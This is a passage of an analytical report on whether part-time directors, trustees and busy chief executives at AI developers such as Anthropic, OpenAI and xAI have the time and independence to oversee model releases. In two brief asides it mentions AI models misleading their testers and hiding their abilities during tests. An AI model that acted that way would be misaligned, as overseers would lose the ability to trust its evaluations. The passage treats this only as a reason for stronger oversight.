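| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic director | Spark Capital, an investment firm | May 2026 |
| *Vacant since May 2026* | Anthropic director | Jay Kreps's former seat | October 2026 |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of Anthropic's trust | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic trustee | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | October 2026 |
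| Ben Bernanke | Anthropic trustee | Fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank | July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Anthropic trustee | Harvard physicist and government science adviser | October 2026 |
| *Vacant since August 2026* | Anthropic trustee | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's former seat | October 2026 |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of OpenAI's board | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI company | Late 2025 |
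| Zico Kolter | Chair of OpenAI's safety committee | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Late 2025 |
| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI safety committee | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Late 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI safety committee | Retired general who heads a Vanderbilt University institute | Late 2025 |
| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI safety committee | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Late 2025 |

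Job titles are only a rough guide to how much time someone has. Bernanke and Liddell have left the posts that made their names, so they may have more time than their colleagues. Narasimhan runs another company, which is the situation Stein and Zhao studied. If a major drug trial failed at Novartis in the week before Anthropic released a model, he would probably put Novartis first, as his job there requires. Shah and Fontaine run non-profits, which the studies of listed companies do not cover, but a funding crisis at either one would make similar demands on their time.

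The two Amodeis work at Anthropic full time, so they have the time and know the details, but they can hardly provide an independent check on decisions they helped make. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. A chair normally has a large say in what the board discusses, so an outside director with little time may depend on her to put a safety problem on the agenda.

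Several of the outsiders are also new. Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment to the trust in July, and Stubbs followed in October. At the end of October, half of the trustees had served for less than four months. A new overseer needs extra hours to learn how the company tests its models, and doesn't yet know which staff to ask when a summary seems to leave out problems.

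Expertise can make up for some lack of time. Kolter, a machine learning researcher, seems the member of OpenAI's committee best placed to spot a weak test quickly. Anthropic's filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the four serving trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

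That criticism may be too harsh on Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs uses AI tools daily in his research and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce AI-assisted results. He also belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology. This experience is useful for questioning test results, though he would still have to learn how AI models can mislead the people testing them.

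### Two empty seats

Kreps, who was chief executive of Confluent, left Anthropic's board in May 2026. As of October 7, the trust had not replaced him. loops presumes that he left over a conflict of interest, but that is a guess. His departure reduced the number of outside directors from five to four, so each had about a quarter more work if they divided it evenly. The board also lost his experience of building and running a software company, which may be harder to replace than his hours.

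The vacancy also affected votes. The trust elects four of the seven directors, who could outvote the other three if they agreed. With Kreps's seat empty, each side had three directors, and the charter in force in October let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over delaying a model. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so overseers with too little time to fill a vacancy could lose influence without anyone taking it from them.

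The trust itself has had a vacancy since August, when Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. Still, if trustees see the company as a possible employer, they may find it harder to oppose its executives, even though they own no stock.

Outsiders can find out little about the trustees' working conditions. Anthropic promises to brief the trustees regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risks, but its policy does not set a minimum number of briefings or give them their own staff. As loops pointed out in October, the trust agreement was not public and the trust did not have to make public filings. The trustees may well meet often and question executives closely, but in early October outsiders could not check this from the trust's own documents.

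### Reports, releases and calendars

Directors can probably find the time to read a developer's risk reports. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the analysis of one threat, that a model might act against its developers' intentions in high-stakes work, starts on page 17 and runs past page 80. If a director needs five minutes for each technical page, 80 pages take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so reading 80 pages of each would take about 13 to 27 hours a year. That is 6% to 12% of the 228 hours a year that a seat on an ordinary board took in 2011, by the estimate in the previous section.

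A director who relies on the report learns only what its writers chose to include. To find out whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test, for example, the director would have to question the people who ran the test and perhaps ask for another one. That might take several days and has to happen at the right time.

The timing is harder to manage than the reading, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. In February 2026 it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. By late October, Mowshowitz was discussing customers' reactions to Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Anthropic then introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Announcements*. It therefore had at least six models in about nine months, compared with two to four Risk Reports a year. A board that met only once a quarter would often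 learn about a new model after customers had started to use it.

Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Suppose staff start using such a model on March 1 and the company makes that determination on March 10. The analysis is then due by April 9. If the board next meets on May 15, the model will have been in use for nearly eleven weeks by then. The executives could tell the directors sooner, and the trustees might hear at a briefing. For full Risk Reports, the policy requires executives to send their decision promptly to the board and the trustees, but it sets out no similar step for these shorter analyses.

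Anthropic's board seems able to act between quarterly meetings when executives bring it something to approve. The current policy requires the board to approve every change to the text, after consulting the trustees. If the same rule applied throughout the year, the directors approved five versions between February 24 and July 8, or about one a month. Some of the changes were minor clarifications that would have taken little time.

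Executives can also slow the pace themselves. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. The pause gives directors and trustees more time to examine the next model, but this helps only if they use the time and the executives do not end the pause before the overseers have finished.

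### The chance that several overseers are distracted at once

The studies of ordinary companies allow a rough estimate of how often distraction might leave a small group of overseers short of attention. Masulis and Zhang classed 21.9% of independent directors as preoccupied in a typical year. Take a group of three, such as the three directors whom Anthropic's trust had elected by October 2026. If each has a 21.9% chance of being distracted in a given year and the distractions are independent, the chance that all three remain attentive is 0.781³, or about 48%. The other probabilities follow:

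*at least one distracted = 1 − 0.781³ ≈ 52%*

*at least two distracted = 3 × 0.219² × 0.781 + 0.219³ ≈ 12%*

The chance that all three directors are distracted in the same year is 0.219³, or about 1%. If two attentive directors can cover for a third, the group would struggle only when at least two are distracted, about one year in eight. If only one of the three understands the tests, the group would struggle whenever that director is distracted, more than one year in five (21.9%).

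These figures probably understate the chance that everyone is distracted at once, because some events, such as a stock-market listing, occupy a whole board. Anthropic filed a confidential draft for its listing in June 2026, published the filing on October 26 and began presenting the offer to investors on November 10, the day after it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It had raised $81.3 billion by the time trading began later that month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Directors have legal duties over the accuracy of such a filing, so all of them had an urgent reason to spend time on it rather than on the new models. SpaceX's board had a similar task when that company went public in June.

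An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 10% of years a shared event distracts all three directors, and that in other years each has an independent 13.2% chance of distraction. Each director's overall risk is still 21.9%, but the risk to the group is different:

| | All distractions independent | Some distractions shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three distracted | 52% | 41% |
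| At least two distracted | 12% | 14% |
| All three distracted | 1% | 10% |

With shared events, the group is fully attentive in more years, but the chance that nobody is paying close attention rises about tenfold. This is probably worse for safety, since one attentive director may be enough to ask for a delay. Nobody has measured how often shared events distract the overseers of AI developers, so the 10% is only illustrative.

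The 21.9% may also be wrong for these people. The most common distraction behind it was a falling share price at a director's other company. A Harvard physicist doesn't face that risk, while the chief executive of a global drug company may face larger ones. The figure also counts only long distractions, so it leaves out a busy fortnight that coincides with a release. But it is a yearly figure, so it overstates the chance that a director is distracted on any particular day. If every counted distraction lasted half a year, that daily chance would be about 11%, and the chance that at least one of three directors was distracted that day would be about 29%.

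### Whether part-time overseers can be enough

A safety committee of part-time directors could rely on expert staff and outside evaluators for some of its checking, much as an audit committee relies on auditors. A specialist who spent 40 hours on a model's test results might find that engineers had tested the model without the tools that customers will have. A director with no technical training could understand that finding in a minute and ask the engineers to repeat the tests with them.

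Anthropic's policy includes several parts of such a system. Outside reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Report, so executives would find it hard to give the board a version that staff knew to be false. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports, and Anthropic must promptly tell it about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Mowshowitz also understands the October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept "embedded evaluators", presumably outside testers who work inside the company, whether or not its rivals do.

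These arrangements are weaker than a financial audit in some important ways. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The trustees can request a review in other cases, but they must already know enough to see that it is worthwhile. An outside firm separately checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or methods for outside reviews of this kind, and calls its approach an experiment.

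The reviewers may also report too late. Anthropic sends them the Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and the trustees, and asks for comments within 30 days. The overseers might therefore wait up to 37 days for an independent opinion on a decision the executives have already made. Anthropic intends to work towards completing the outside review before the board and the trustees consider the report, which would help a great deal.

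Part-time overseers with good support seem adequate for slower decisions, such as whether to change the safety framework or whether last quarter's risk assessment was convincing. They are less well placed to stop a particular release, because someone has to alert them in the few weeks, or sometimes days, when it can still be stopped. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself briefs the trustees, so trustees with only a few hours a week depend largely on the people they oversee to tell them when their attention is most needed.

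## Does a chief executive with other companies run each one worse?

At several frontier AI developers, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision to release a model. The chief executive's time may therefore matter more for safety than any director's, because a distracted chief executive may make a bad decision rather than just fail to notice one. Most research on the subject concerns chief executives who also sit on another company's board, which is a much smaller commitment than running a second company. The largest recent study excludes people who run two companies.

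### Seats on other companies' boards

A chief executive who joins another board gives up some time but may learn something useful. Zhu (2019), in *Do CEOs' Outside Directorships Affect the Performance of Their Own Firms?*, found that one outside seat benefited the chief executive's own shareholders, while several seats led to a decline in performance. The gain was larger for chief executives who had never sat on an outside board and for those with weaker general management skills. Zhu takes this as a sign that chief executives were learning from the outside seat, because these two groups had the most to learn.

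The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study of whether chief executives cut research spending to meet short-term profit targets, an outcome closer to safety. The study used 12,675 American company-years from 2004 to 2018. Chief executives with one or two outside board seats were significantly less likely to make such cuts, but the benefit disappeared at three or more. It was strongest at companies under heavy short-term pressure, such as those that would otherwise just miss a target. Safety testing resembles research in that the costs come now and the benefits later, so a chief executive who protects one may also protect the other. But a company can keep its research budget intact while moving money from safety to new products, and that shift would not appear in the study's data.

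*Does It Pay to Sit on Boards Other Than Your Own?*, by Shi, Wang and Zhu, uses a much larger sample of 8,350 chief executives of listed American companies, covering 43,243 company-years from 2001 to 2023. Companies whose chief executives held outside seats had a lower Tobin's Q, but they were also typically about three times as large as the others, and larger companies tend to have a lower Q. The paper therefore compares each chief executive's years with an outside seat to the same person's years without one, adjusting for the company's size, profit and debt. Q relative to the industry was 0.024 higher in the years with an outside seat, a gain of 1.6% for a company with a Q of 1.5. Holding three or more seats more than cancelled that gain.

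Board seats in other industries raised the value of the chief executive's own company, but seats in the same industry or at competitors made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that chief executives bring back practices their own industry doesn't already use.

These estimates call for caution. Shi and colleagues also made an estimate using flight connections, since direct flights make a distant board seat easier to accept, and got about 0.33, fourteen times the original figure. A gap that wide suggests that at least one method is measuring something else, such as the advantages of a headquarters in a well-connected city. They also found that chief executives of underperforming companies were more likely to hold three or more seats, so poor performance may explain some of the apparent harm from having many seats.

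Other researchers have found harm from outside seats in general. In *How CEO Membership on Outside Boards Affects Managerial Efficiency*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Mutlu, Mutlu and Sauerwald describe a study of mergers that eliminated a board on which a chief executive sat, much like Hauser's study of directors. They measured how well managers turned company resources into revenue, compared with others in the industry. By their estimate, accepting a new seat moves an average chief executive down to the bottom quarter on this measure. That is a surprisingly large effect for a job that takes a few weeks a year. The effect reversed when the outside board included at least three chief executives, from whom the newcomer could presumably learn.

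Balsmeier, Buchwald and Peters (2011), in *Outside Board Memberships of CEOs*, studied 88 of Germany's largest companies over 707 company-years from 1996 to 2008. Return on assets was about 1.25 percentage points lower when the chief executive held at least one outside seat, a large difference given an average of 3.9%. The number of seats made no detectable difference, although a second or third seat should have lowered returns further if lack of time were the cause. The researchers instead suspect entrenchment, meaning that chief executives with outside seats tend to be powerful enough to resist their own boards. Companies forced out about 4% of chief executives with outside seats each year, compared with 9% of those without. The difference in return on assets was no longer significant when the researchers also counted seats at companies in which the chief executive's own company held a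 stake of 5% or more, which the main analysis had excluded.

*CEO busyness and firm performance* (Harymawan, Nasih and colleagues, 2019) examined 876 company-years at 268 listed Indonesian companies from 2014 to 2017. In more than half of those company-years, the chief executive held two or more outside seats. Return on assets was 1.33 points lower in these cases after adjustments for size, debt and other differences. Before the adjustments, the gap was only about half a point and could have been due to chance. The comparison was mainly between different companies, so selection could also explain the result. The gap was concentrated among chief executives with five years or less in the job and was close to zero for those who had served longer.

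Two other Indonesian studies both cover 2010 to 2018. *CEO busyness and investment efficiency* reports that companies with busy chief executives invested less efficiently and tended to invest too much, but *Busy CEOs and financial reporting quality* reports better accounts at companies with busy directors.

These results may differ partly because the studies measure different things. The German, Indonesian and merger studies mostly measure current profit or efficiency, while Tobin's Q reflects what investors expect later. An outside seat could reduce a company's profit this year and still bring in an idea that raises profit in five years. The American studies that separate small numbers of seats from large ones all find no benefit from three or more. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommends that chief executives sit on no more than two outside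 boards.

### Effort and the use of working hours

Golf is a better measure of a chief executive's effort than outside board seats, which involve work the executive may learn from. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2014), in *Shirking CEOs*, counted the rounds that chief executives of S&P 1500 companies played. According to Auburn University, the counts came from the United States Golf Association's handicap records for 2008 to 2012. In the quarter of cases with the most golf, the chief executive played at least 22 rounds a year. Those companies' return on assets was more than one percentage point lower than the others', and their Tobin's Q was almost 10% lower than at similar companies.

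A chief executive might golf more because the company is already struggling, so the researchers also looked only at the golf that the weather near headquarters could explain. Good weather encourages golf but should have little other effect on most companies' profits. Companies whose chief executives golfed heavily still did worse. The link was concentrated in fast-growing industries, where a chief executive's effort may matter more. AI is growing very fast, which is one reason to take the finding seriously here.

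Lost time alone probably can't explain effects of this size. If a round takes five hours, 22 rounds take 110 hours, about half the time one board seat takes. Heavy golfing is more likely a sign of low effort in general. Biggerstaff and colleagues found that chief executives played less when they owned more of the company. A founder with a large stake who spends time away from one company to work at another isn't shirking in this sense, so the study is weak evidence about such founders.

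The study does suggest that boards are slow to act against established leaders. New chief executives who played a lot of golf were less likely to keep doing so, but the threat of discipline seemed to have little effect on long-serving ones. The published 2017 version, *FORE! An Analysis of CEO Shirking*, adds that chief executives with less independent boards also appear to escape discipline.

How chief executives spend their working hours also matters. *CEO behavior and firm performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) sorted 1,114 chief executives in six countries into two types by applying a machine learning algorithm to their diaries. "Leaders" spent more time in meetings with senior executives from several departments, while "managers" spent more time in individual meetings with people in core functions such as production. Companies that hired leaders performed better, though a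 new chief executive took three years to make a difference. Some companies may still need a manager. *Ceo Behavior and Firm Performance*, another version of the paper, estimated that 17% of the chief executives did not suit their companies.

Someone running two companies would probably have to work like a leader, through other senior executives, and on average that doesn't seem to be a handicap. But each diary covered only one working week (Bandiera et al., 2017), and the study did not test how many hours a chief executive can spend elsewhere before the company suffers. The three-year delay also suggests any harm from divided attention might appear long after the attention lapsed.

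### How running a second company differs

Suppose a chief executive works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, or 3,000 hours a year. With the 2011 estimate of 228 hours for a board seat, and five hours for a round of golf, the commitments compare as follows:

| Outside commitment | Hours a year | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| 22 rounds of golf | 110 | 4% |
| One board seat | 228 | 8% |
| Three board seats | 684 | 23% |
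| A second company, with time split equally | 1,500 | 50% |

A chief executive who splits their time equally between two companies spends as much time away from each as six or seven board seats would take. Hardly any chief executive in these studies held that many. Shi and colleagues also excluded cases in which a chief executive managed more than one company, so their results do not cover this arrangement.

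A second company does not necessarily do several times as much harm as three board seats, as extending the trend would suggest, because its own senior staff can do much of the work. But an outside director can miss a meeting or resign from the board when their main company is in difficulty. A chief executive whose two companies both have a crisis in the same week does not have those options.

Safety decisions depend heavily on what happens when the chief executive is unavailable. Suppose that on Monday a safety team finds that a model due for release on Friday gives unexpectedly good help with cyberattacks, and the chief executive is spending the week at another company. The model waits if its release needs the chief executive's signature, but customers get it if the release goes ahead unless the chief executive stops it. The chief executive might also sign on Thursday night after a five-minute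 call. This hurried approval may be the most likely failure, and it would be hard to detect afterwards because it would look like a normal one.

### Elon Musk's divided time

Elon Musk is the chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its stock-market listing. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which had bought the social network X the year before. Musk also runs Tesla. According to Moneywise, the prospectus acknowledges that he "does not devote his full time and attention" to SpaceX, and mentions his involvement in Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and The Boring Company, which digs tunnels.

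These mergers show that the number of companies a chief executive runs can be a poor measure of their workload. Musk has fewer separate companies to run than in early 2025, but he still has the same businesses to oversee. SpaceX now has three lines of business (space, connectivity and AI), and plans a fully reusable rocket and data centres in orbit. Musk therefore has to divide his time between xAI's models, rockets, satellites and Tesla's cars. The AI business also has pressing problems. In the month of the merger, Ireland's data protection regulator opened a large inquiry into xAI's model Grok, and authorities in several countries have been investigating allegations that people used the company's AI products to make sexual images of others without their consent.

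Neither SpaceX nor Tesla requires Musk to work a minimum amount of time. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* points out that Tesla set no such condition despite giving him a massive pay package, which shareholders have fought over in court. SpaceX has committed itself not to remove him as chief executive or chair, but he has made no commitment in return about how much time he will give the company.

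Musk has used this freedom. Bebchuk and Kastiel write that he spent substantial time away from Tesla while he was buying Twitter (now X), and again while he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. He left DOGE at the end of May 2025. That July, SpaceX told investors that he might again "devote significant time and energy" to politics, according to The Daily Beast's *SpaceX Warns Investors About Major Elon Musk ‘Risk Factor’*.

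In 2022, the year Musk bought Twitter, Tesla's net profit more than doubled to about $12.6 billion, although its share price fell by about 65%. In the first quarter of 2025, while he was at DOGE, Tesla's profit fell 71% from a year earlier and its car deliveries fell 13%.

It is hard to judge from either period how Musk's divided attention affected Tesla. He completed the Twitter purchase in late October 2022, so Tesla had already earned most of that year's profit. Rising interest rates pushed down the shares of many fast-growing companies that year, and Musk sold Tesla shares to help pay for the deal. In early 2025, Tesla was refitting its factories for a new version of its best-selling car while competitors gained ground. No statistical method could separate these causes with only one company and two episodes.

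Musk's politics also put off some of Tesla's customers in 2025. This harm from his outside work was separate from lost time, since Tesla could have lost those customers even if he had worked there 60 hours a week. His outside work also harmed SpaceX in August 2024, when Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of its satellite internet business, Starlink, over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brazil eventually seized $3.3 million from Starlink and X.

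### The case that Musk's companies benefit

Musk's defenders can point to how well his companies have done. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day of trading in June. In the second quarter of 2026, Starlink's revenue rose 66% to $4.3 billion and its subscribers doubled to 12 million, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. SpaceX's results suggest that divided attention is not always ruinous.

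But, as with able directors who hold many seats, good results don't show whether the companies would have done better with more of his time. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because few people write about founders who ran two companies and lost both.

SpaceX's results also vary between its businesses. Only Starlink made a profit, and the AI unit lost $1.26 billion in the quarter. The shares fell 11% after these results, the company's first since listing. None of this shows neglect, since SpaceX had deliberately raised its spending on infrastructure and research to $18 billion, from less than $3 billion a year earlier. Still, the success of Starlink, an established business, is weak evidence that SpaceX's chief executive has enough time for a young AI business that is growing and changing quickly.

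A better argument is that the companies can share resources. SpaceX and Tesla are planning a chip factory called Terafab, which SpaceX hopes will ease its shortage of AI chips. Tesla also invested $2 billion in xAI, which is why it now holds SpaceX shares (Phillips, 2026, *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight*). One person in charge of both companies may settle in a day what two separate managements would negotiate over for months. Some benefit is plausible, since Shi and colleagues found gains from outside seats at suppliers and customers. However, Tesla has signed only a framework agreement for Terafab and has no obligation to stay in the project.

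Sharing can also help one company by taking resources from another. When Musk took over Twitter, he brought in engineers from Tesla, who could not work on Tesla's cars while they were there. Benefits to the business may also do little for safety. More chips would help xAI train larger models sooner, but it would still need people with time to test those models and a chief executive with time to consider the results.

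### Demis Hassabis and Liang Wenfeng

As of 2025, Demis Hassabis, like Musk, ran an AI developer and another company at the same time. He was chief executive of both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company he founded in 2021. His two jobs overlap more than Musk's do, because Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. What he learns about biology at Isomorphic may help him judge a biosecurity test at DeepMind. Both companies also belong to Alphabet, Google's parent, so his superiors there could tell him to give up one job if he neglected the other.

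Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 with financing from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded earlier. DeepSeek might not exist without the fund's money and computing power, so the other company was a clear advantage at the start. But if markets suddenly fell in the week before DeepSeek released a model, Liang might have to turn to High-Flyer, much like the distracted executives whom Stein and Zhao studied. Outsiders can't easily tell how much time he still gives the fund, since neither company has had to publish a prospectus like SpaceX's.

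### Whether a strong deputy solves the problem

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has managed its daily operations for many years. SpaceX's *Q2 2026 Earnings Transcript* (2026) shows her presenting the company's results with Musk and the finance chief. A deputy like her can make up for many of the hours a chief executive spends elsewhere, and may run daily operations better than the chief executive would.

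There is little direct evidence on how much deputies help. Balsmeier and colleagues found that German chief executives with larger management boards held more outside board seats, and suggested that a larger team might free up the chief executive's time. This may explain why some chief executives take on outside work, but it doesn't show that the work leaves their companies unharmed.

Delegation seems easiest when the goal is clear and everyone can see whether the deputy has met it, as with launching satellites on schedule. Safety decisions are harder to delegate because people may disagree about whether a test result is serious enough to justify a delay. Because Musk is also SpaceX's technical chief, such a dispute could easily end up with him anyway. SpaceX warns investors that losing him "could significantly disrupt our management structure", according to Washington Technology. That warning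 gives little reason to think his deputies could fully replace him, though companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

A deputy for safety would need the authority to stop a release as well as the time to study the tests. The "risk owners" in xAI's 2025 framework are one form of such delegation. If a risk owner can hold back a model until the chief executive has reviewed the evidence, the chief executive's absence only delays the release. But a dangerous model could be released during that absence if the risk owner needs permission to hold it back.

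Even a deputy with that authority may lose it in a dispute. A chief executive with little time but full control can step in at the last moment and order a release over the deputy's objections, perhaps after spending an hour on test results that the deputy had studied for three months.

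## When do a leader's private investments distort the company's decisions?

An honest chief executive can study a deal carefully and still judge it badly if they own part of the company on the other side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit about a traffic accident. Everyone read the same case file and could earn money by accurately guessing what a judge would award. When participants learned which side they represented before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how people read the evidence, despite the reward for accuracy. Having an executive leave the room for a vote may therefore not remove the bias, because they have usually read the file by then and may have written the summary that the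 directors are using.

### Deals between companies and their insiders

Related-party transactions can harm a company if an insider uses them to move the company's money elsewhere, a practice economists call tunnelling. They can also help the company, because an insider may know the other business better than any outsider could.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from companies with a controlling shareholder. Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010), in *Tunneling Through Intercorporate Loans*, traced how such shareholders took billions of yuan out of hundreds of Chinese listed companies between 1996 and 2006. Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2006), in *Tunneling, Propping, and Expropriation*, studied Hong Kong companies that announced deals with their controlling shareholders. These companies' share prices fell on average, and performed worse than those of companies announcing similar deals with outsiders.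 There was little sign that investors had discounted the shares beforehand, so investors probably could not predict which controlling shareholders would take advantage.

In *Private Benefits of Control*, Dyck and Zingales (2004) estimated the value of control to an insider from 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries. It averaged 14% of a company's equity, with country averages ranging from −4% to 65%. These estimates include every private benefit of control, not only favourable deals.

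Studies of American companies found weaker effects. Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2010), in *Valuation of Firms That Disclose Related Party Transactions*, found lower values at S&P 1500 companies that reported such deals, though this may be because weakly governed companies make more of them. Ryngaert and Thomas (2012), in *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same*, found no significant overall link with company value. However, deals that began after the other party became an insider were associated with lower profitability and a higher risk of financial distress. Earlier deals looked harmless, which makes sense because the company had negotiated them with an outsider.

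### Sam Altman's pay and portfolio

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024 and holds no OpenAI shares directly, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. He has stakes in hundreds of startups and has pledged some of those stakes as collateral for a credit line that he uses to invest in more startups. Tech Brew reports that at a trial in May 2026 he also acknowledged an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a startup investor he used to run.

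Sam Altman holds few shares in OpenAI, an arrangement that dates from the company's origins as a nonprofit. This may help safety, because he gains little from a rushed release that raises the company's value. But it also means that his wealth depends mainly on other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI.

The trial arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs.

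The size of a contract is a poor guide to the size of the conflict of interest. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. Helion made up about 40% of that fortune, so a much smaller deal with Helion could matter far more to him.

### What is known about the Helion deals

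Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and chaired its board until March 2026. GeekWire reports that he put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round in 2021. Some of what followed rests on documents and sworn testimony, and some only on the *Journal*'s reporting:

| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Altman owned about a third of Helion, worth some $1.65 billion, in late 2025 | Court disclosures and his testimony |
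| In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and vouched for the deal | His testimony |
| OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024 on possible future power purchases | His testimony |
| They made a second agreement in March 2026 | His testimony, though he said he did not know its details |
| He proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million, at a price that valued Helion at about $35 billion | *Wall Street Journal* |
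| OpenAI declined, but obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035 | *Wall Street Journal* |
| He asked SoftBank, then finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, to back Helion too | *Wall Street Journal* |

OpenAI had bought no power from Helion by the time of the trial, and Helion had no revenue. The *Journal* reported that when Altman made his proposal, Helion was short of cash and behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. Fifty gigawatts is roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams, a great deal to expect within a decade from a technology that nobody has yet made commercially viable.

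Altman's interest does not prove that the power agreements were bad for OpenAI. An AI developer needs enormous amounts of electricity, and an option to buy may cost little. Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant from 2028, although as a major investor in OpenAI it is not a complete outsider.

### What Altman stood to gain

Investors had previously valued Helion at $5.4 billion. A valuation of $35 billion, about 6.5 times as high, would have raised Altman's $1.65 billion stake to about $10.7 billion before dilution by the new shares, a paper gain of roughly $9 billion.

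He could not have spent that gain unless he found buyers at the new price. A better measure of the conflict is how much of OpenAI's money would have ended up benefiting him if the price was too high. Suppose Helion was really worth $5.4 billion, the round raised the planned $1 billion, and the $35 billion included this new money:

*OpenAI's share of Helion = $0.5 billion ÷ $35 billion ≈ 1.43%*

*real value of that share = 1.43% × ($5.4 billion + $1 billion) ≈ $91 million*

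*OpenAI's loss = $500 million − $91 million = $409 million*

Helion's existing shareholders would have gained what OpenAI lost. Altman held about 31% of Helion ($1.65 billion ÷ $5.4 billion), so he would have gained about $125 million from OpenAI's loss and about the same amount from the losses of the round's other investors. OpenAI would have lost nothing if Helion was really worth $34 billion before the round, but Altman had little personal reason to check whether it was.

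Paying him in OpenAI shares would not have solved this. He would have needed to own about 31% of OpenAI for his share of its loss to equal his gain, and boards normally grant a hired chief executive far less.

Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, much lower than the proposed $35 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*). At the June valuation, a $500 million investment made at $35 billion would have been worth about $221 million. This suggests that the proposed price was too high, although OpenAI's refusal to invest may have put off other investors.

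OpenAI may have helped Helion get even the lower price. According to the *Journal*, Helion told prospective investors about its power agreement with OpenAI, and the investor it expected to lead the round, Thrive Capital, has close ties to Altman. So OpenAI may have increased its chief executive's wealth by signing an agreement, without investing anything. Other backers are less connected to him. According to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), the American government planned to invest $175 million in Helion in October.

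### How the checks worked

OpenAI's checks may well have prevented a bad investment. Altman took no part in the formal decision, employees who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology, and OpenAI rejected the proposal. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman's recusal or the employees' doubts mattered more. After Altman's removal and return in 2023, a new board set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, but OpenAI has not published its rules or said what it concluded about Helion.

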